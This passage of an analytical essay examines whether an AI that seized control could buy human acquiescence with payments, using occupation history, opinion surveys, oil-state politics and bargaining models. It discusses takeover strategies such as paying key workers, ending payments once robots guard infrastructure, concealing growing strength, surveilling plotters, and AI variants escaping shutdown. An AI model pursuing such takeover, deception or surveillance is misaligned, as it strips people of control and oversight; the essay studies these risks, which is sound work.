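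An income of $10,000 would be far more than a farm labourer in Malawi earns now, but a large pay cut for most Americans. An AI that wanted to please people in rich countries, which control most of the data centres and many of the strongest armies, would have to offer them more. Giving $50,000 to each of the 1.4 billion people in those countries would cost $70 trillion, nearly as much as giving $10,000 to everyone in the world. These figures are also based on prices staying the same. If AI systems competed with people for land and energy, the same income would buy less of what people need most.

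An AI that bought compliance would really be giving up energy, land and machines that it could have used for its own aims. Suppose that it controlled an economy ten times the size of today's world economy, reinvested everything it did not pay out, and would otherwise double output every year. Paying everyone $10,000 a year forever would set its growth back by about five weeks in total, because the fixed payment would soon become trivial relative to output. If it began with an economy of today's size, the delay would be about 20 months. The AI might consider even that delay worthwhile. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose very little from a delay of a few years and could lose everything in a failed coup.

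Economists disagree sharply about when output could be ten times larger. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do but expect advanced economies to grow by perhaps 4 to 5 per cent a year over the next 10 to 15 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about half a century. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as suggesting growth of 10 to 15 per cent, which would take 16 to 24 years, and another forecast that output will double every year, which would take a little over three. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the only one in which Moll and Imas find double-digit growth, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030.

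On all but the fastest of these forecasts, paying everyone would be expensive in the years when an AI most needed people to cooperate, so it would probably have to pay selectively. If 100 million people ran the world's power stations, ports, networks, police forces and armies, paying each of them $100,000 a year would cost $10 trillion, or about 8 per cent of today's world output. Everyone else would get promises, or whatever the AI could persuade their own governments to pay.

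## Whether people would accept, and whether the payments would last

Even if an AI could afford to pay everyone, people would have to accept the bargain and have some reason to expect the payments to continue. Nobody has lived under an AI ruler, so the evidence on acceptance comes mainly from surveys. The evidence on whether payments would last comes from bargaining theory and from human rulers who did not depend on their people for income.

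### Reasons people might accept

No occupier has offered anything close to what an AI might. American aid to western Germany came to about $60 a head, or roughly $800 at today's prices. An income of $10,000 a year would provide more than that every month. An AI could also pay everyone directly through their bank accounts. Much of the trouble that aid has caused came from armed groups that stole it or attacked the projects, and bank payments are harder to steal than convoys of grain.

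Many people also feel that they have little control to lose. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,594 people, respondents' average agreement that anonymous forces make the decisions affecting their lives was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of them were in versions of the experiment that dealt with AI, which may have raised the figure. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Nearly half said that a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing, and more than a third thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives.

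People might never face a clear choice about AI rule. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. In CIP's survey, half of respondents wanted an AI to help them understand community issues while they made the decision, and 31 per cent would let one write their arguments. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to hand over one decision after another, because the AI decides better and because it is convenient, until they live as if under a guardian. He thinks this would happen even if the AI acted only in their interests.

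### Reasons they might refuse

Most people would be neither starving nor defeated when an AI made its offer. Edelstein found that occupations usually failed where people did not need help rebuilding. A Berliner in 1945 could compare the Americans with bombing and the Red Army, but someone with a home, a job and a vote would compare an AI's offer with what they already had.

Most people reject AI rule when pollsters ask about it directly. Only 3.7 per cent of CIP's respondents wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Nearly two-thirds said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. Rutgers found that fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans, parole or medical priority.

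Monthly payments from someone else's robots may be less attractive than they sound, because they would give people neither the work nor the ownership they say they want. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI job losses by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent preferred direct income support. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes the same firm's poll of 12,000 people about such a world. Few welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working, and the most popular answer on who should own the robots was that every citizen should have an equal share.

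If an AI paid everyone's income, everyone would depend on payments as benefit recipients do now. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept faster benefit decisions from an AI that wrongly rejected more claims. Many would, but benefit recipients had significantly greater reservations.

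Krook argues that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. He compares people under a benevolent AI to the "happy slaves" described by American slave owners, who claimed that food and shelter compensated slaves for their lost freedom. Krook argues that people should refuse such an exchange, but he fears that they will accept it.

### The price of an election

Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) estimated how much extra income would persuade people to give up free elections in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*. They showed respondents in eight countries pairs of imaginary societies, which differed at random in income, safety, elections and other features, and asked which they would rather live in. They defined the price of elections as the extra income at which people chose a society without elections about as often as one with them.

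| Country | Extra income the median person would need, as a share of the national average | Range for the middle half of people |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 152–190% |
| United States | 119% | 91–151% |
| Mexico | 90% | 79–103% |
| South Africa | 80% | 65–101% |
| Philippines | 67% | 53–92% |
| India (cities) | 46% | 27–76% |
| Singapore | 41% | 34–50% |
| China (cities) | 27% | 19–36% |

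The study put average American income at $6,000 a month, so the median American would want about an extra $86,000 a year. Paying that to some 270 million adults would cost $23 trillion a year, about three-quarters of American output, and half of them would still want more. The median price in Chinese cities was only 1,350 yuan a month, less than $200. An AI that paid everyone the same would therefore overpay in some countries and pay too little in others.

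Extra income also mattered less to people the more they already had. Raising an imaginary income from half the national average to the average made a society noticeably more attractive, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly did. So an AI that had already made people rich would need to pay them more for the same concession. But the highest income offered was about 2.8 times the average, and no offer included a cure for cancer, so the survey doesn't show how people would respond to wealth on the scale that some AI scenarios describe.

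These prices depend a good deal on the method. In an earlier study of Brazil, France and the United States, *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2023) found that people would give up free elections only if their income at least tripled. The researchers thought it very unlikely that any offer could win over a majority in those countries.

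People respond very differently when a survey question about unelected rule promises several benefits together. Afrobarometer's *Democracy and its discontented* reports that in 2022, 72 per cent of South Africans were willing to forgo elections if an unelected government could impose law and order and deliver houses and jobs. Yet in 2025, 61 per cent rejected rule by one person. Unlike the 2022 respondents, who were told that the government would deliver, those in 2025 had to guess what such a ruler would do.

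### What the surveys can and cannot predict

Answers about AI rule also vary widely with the wording. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41 per cent of likely American voters under 40 favoured taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most policy decisions. That is about eleven times the share in CIP's survey who wanted an AI to decide for them. CIP's respondents were also mostly young, but they could choose an AI that merely helped. Many of the 41 per cent may have been expressing contempt for politicians.

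Opinions can also change quickly. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. Attitudes that follow party politics this closely are a poor guide to what people would do under a ruler they have never experienced. Most occupied Germans told pollsters they preferred economic security to political freedoms, but West Berliners changed their answer during the blockade.

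The larger difficulty is that surveys measure approval, whereas an AI would need only acquiescence. In Iraq, attacks fell steeply while most people still opposed the foreign troops. There could likewise be little unrest even if a large majority opposed AI rule. The surveys are more useful for judging how an AI might present itself. It would meet much less opposition as an adviser to elected politicians than as their replacement, and people might not believe its promises. In Blue Rose's polling, 56 per cent of Americans distrusted leaders who said that AI would create gains for everyone. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 37 per cent of people distrust AI companies but only 16 per cent distrust the chatbots, so an offer might be better received if it came from the AI itself.

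These surveys provide little information about the determined minority that could make an occupation fail. In the Rasmussen poll, 35 per cent strongly opposed AI control of policy, but people can strongly oppose something without acting against it. If a country had 50 million voters with the same views and one in 1,000 of the strong opponents took up sabotage, there would be 17,500 saboteurs, enough to do serious damage to power lines and data centres.

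Money would be least effective with people inclined to plot against the occupation. Adsera and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest 1 per cent of prices in each country from their 2026 results, because the calculation doesn't work for people who hardly care about extra income. One per cent of American adults is about 2.7 million people. An AI that watched everyone's messages might catch most plotters before they acted, but peace would then depend on surveillance rather than abundance.

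### Why an AI might stop paying

Past occupiers wanted something from the people they paid. The United States wanted Japan as an ally, Israeli builders wanted Palestinian labourers, and American officers in Iraq wanted information. An AI that needed nothing from people would have only one selfish reason to pay them, which is to avoid the cost of their resistance. It would pay if

*b* < *q* × *L*,

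where *b* is the yearly cost of the payments, *q* is how much more likely a serious revolt becomes that year if they stop, and *L* is what the revolt would cost the AI.

Suppose people still run the power stations and ports, and the AI pays 100 million key workers $100,000 each per year, or $10 trillion in total. Stopping the payments would raise the chance of a general strike and widespread sabotage by 50 percentage points, and these would cost the AI $60 trillion, or half a year of today's world output. The expected cost of stopping is therefore $30 trillion (0.5 × 60), which is more than the $10 trillion the AI would save, so it keeps paying.

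Ten years later, robots do the work and guard the sites. People are just as likely to revolt if the money stops, but now they could do only $2 trillion of damage. The expected cost of a revolt is $1 trillion, so the AI saves $9 trillion a year by ending the payments. Even if output has grown tenfold by then, so that the payments take less than 1 per cent of it, the AI still saves the same amount by ending them. It might instead cut the payments to at most $1 trillion, the expected cost of a revolt, which would give the workers at most $10,000 each.

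Something similar happened to the Sons of Iraq when the Iraqi government, which had less use for them than the Americans did, took over paying them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar result with a model in which people and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose the AI cares nothing for people and no longer depends on them. A deal can then leave people better off than before AI only if

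*x* < *γ*,

where *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before, and *γ* is the share of the AI's potential output that they could destroy in a conflict. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, an AI that makes resources 100 times as productive reduces *x* to 1 per cent. If people could destroy 5 per cent of its output, there is room for a deal. If they could destroy only half of 1 per cent, there is none, even though they are asking for so little.

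There is much more room for a deal if the AI depends on people. If it would be only 40 per cent as productive without them, and would still lose 5 per cent of resources in a conflict, a deal is possible as long as people need less than 65 per cent of resources (1 − 0.40 + 0.05). Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI systems will become less dependent and harder to hurt as they grow more capable. If new tasks for people keep appearing, people may keep their leverage.

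The commitment problem could also lead people to resist much earlier. Mohseni draws on a theory of war in which a side whose power is growing cannot convincingly promise to keep to the current terms, so the weakening side may prefer to fight while it can. People who understood this would have the most reason to resist when the AI was most generous. An AI that wanted to avoid such resistance would try to hide how fast it was gaining strength.

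### Oil states

Some human governments already depend little on their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, both compare a future AI-run economy with "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or other resources. Rulers who do not need productive citizens may have less reason to educate or listen to them.

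Research on whether oil money keeps people quiet is divided. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters were less democratic, partly because their governments could tax little and spend generously. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments seized control of the industry from foreign companies in the 1970s. That would make sense if the effect depends on who controls the money.

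In Benjamin Smith's study of 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999, those with more oil wealth had longer-lasting regimes, fewer protests and fewer civil wars. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, the countries most dependent on oil had more protests, but their regimes were no more likely to fall. Payments may therefore reduce protest, while other things, such as loyal security forces and well-organised ruling parties, keep the rulers in power.

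During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain both tried to prevent unrest with money, with different results. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs, including 60,000 posts in the interior ministry, and had only limited protests. But the police were also out in force, and senior clerics condemned demonstrations. In Bahrain, the king promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, three days before a planned day of protest. Mass demonstrations still went ahead, and the government suppressed them with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. Many of the protesters belonged to the Shia majority, and the payment did not address their long-standing complaints of discrimination by the Sunni monarchy.

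When revenue falls, rulers usually try to cut what they can without provoking unrest. Saudi Arabia reduced public employees' allowances in 2016, restored them seven months later amid online calls for protest, and then tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent in 2020. By then the government had jailed many of its critics, and no large protests followed. Algeria was less successful. After oil prices crashed in 1986, it cut imports and spending, and in October 1988 young people rioted in the main cities. The army killed hundreds, but the government could no longer afford to buy acquiescence, so it then legalised opposition parties.

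The Gulf states count against the view that rulers pay only people whose work they need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and citizens make up roughly a tenth of the population. But the citizens receive generous benefits, while the foreigners get wages and can be deported if they make trouble. This fits the inequality better than a theory based on labour alone, because citizens could threaten the ruling families and foreigners mostly could not. Kinship and tradition must matter too, and an AI would not share them.

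An oil monarch also needs human soldiers and police, who have relatives among the citizens. An AI with robot soldiers would lack even that reason to pay. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) therefore proposes that governments tax the use of AI models while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens. Such a law could help restrain a human government that still feared courts or voters, but it would do little against an AI that controlled both.

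### Reasons the payments might continue

The most common reply is that a powerful AI would need almost none of its resources to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny amount for an AI that could capture much of the sun's output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He still thought that a takeover had about an even chance of causing billions of deaths, because growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and it is hard to tell how much protecting it would slow the AI down.

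In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would not spare even the 800 gigawatts needed to keep people alive unless it cared about human survival or its consequences. Prosperity also takes far more energy than survival. An average American uses about 9,000 watts, 90 times what the body needs, so an AI might keep people alive without keeping them comfortable.

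Competition between AI systems might give them a reason to pay people. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that an AI that wants people's output takes less of it if they can flee to a rival. Without a rival, a patient AI still leaves people enough to stay productive, because it will want to take from them again later. If the AI has no lasting stake in their output, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which leaves nothing to steal. The AI then does better to pay in advance for what it wants. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that nobody can punish or escape and that thinks only of the short term.

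This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful, selfish AI must destroy people, but these protections all depend on people producing something worth having. If robots could make the same things more cheaply, no rival would bid for human subjects, and a strike would not hurt the AI.

Several AI systems might still hold one another to promises made to people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding when breaking it is impossible or costly, and suggests that AI agents could make such commitments on others' behalf. For example, one AI might control part of another's electricity supply and cut it off if the payments to people stopped. But the first AI would have to want to enforce the deal, and the two could gain by agreeing to stop the payments and share the savings. Binding commitments would also make threats more credible, which could help an AI extort concessions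 from people.

An AI that valued human welfare would have a reason to pay that did not depend on leverage. If *a* is what people's welfare is worth to the AI in itself, it pays when

*b* < *q* × *L* + *a*.

In the example with robots, the payments would continue if *a* were more than $9 trillion a year. An AI with *a* that high would not really be buying compliance, since it would have the same reason to pay people who complained.

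Writers disagree about how much the AI would need to care about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, compares a weakly aligned AI to people who have discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would probably let the octopuses live, since they would give up so little by doing so. Mohseni expects a little care to be insufficient if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. The care required then approaches perfect alignment. The octopus comparison assumes instead that the AI would respect existing beings without weighing every acre they occupy against its other plans.

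Even a caring AI might not stay that way. It would probably run as many copies and variants, and in Mohseni's model the variants that keep more for themselves spread faster. Generosity therefore survives only while someone reliably punishes the selfish ones, for example by shutting them down. After a takeover, people could no longer punish them, so the generous variants would have to.
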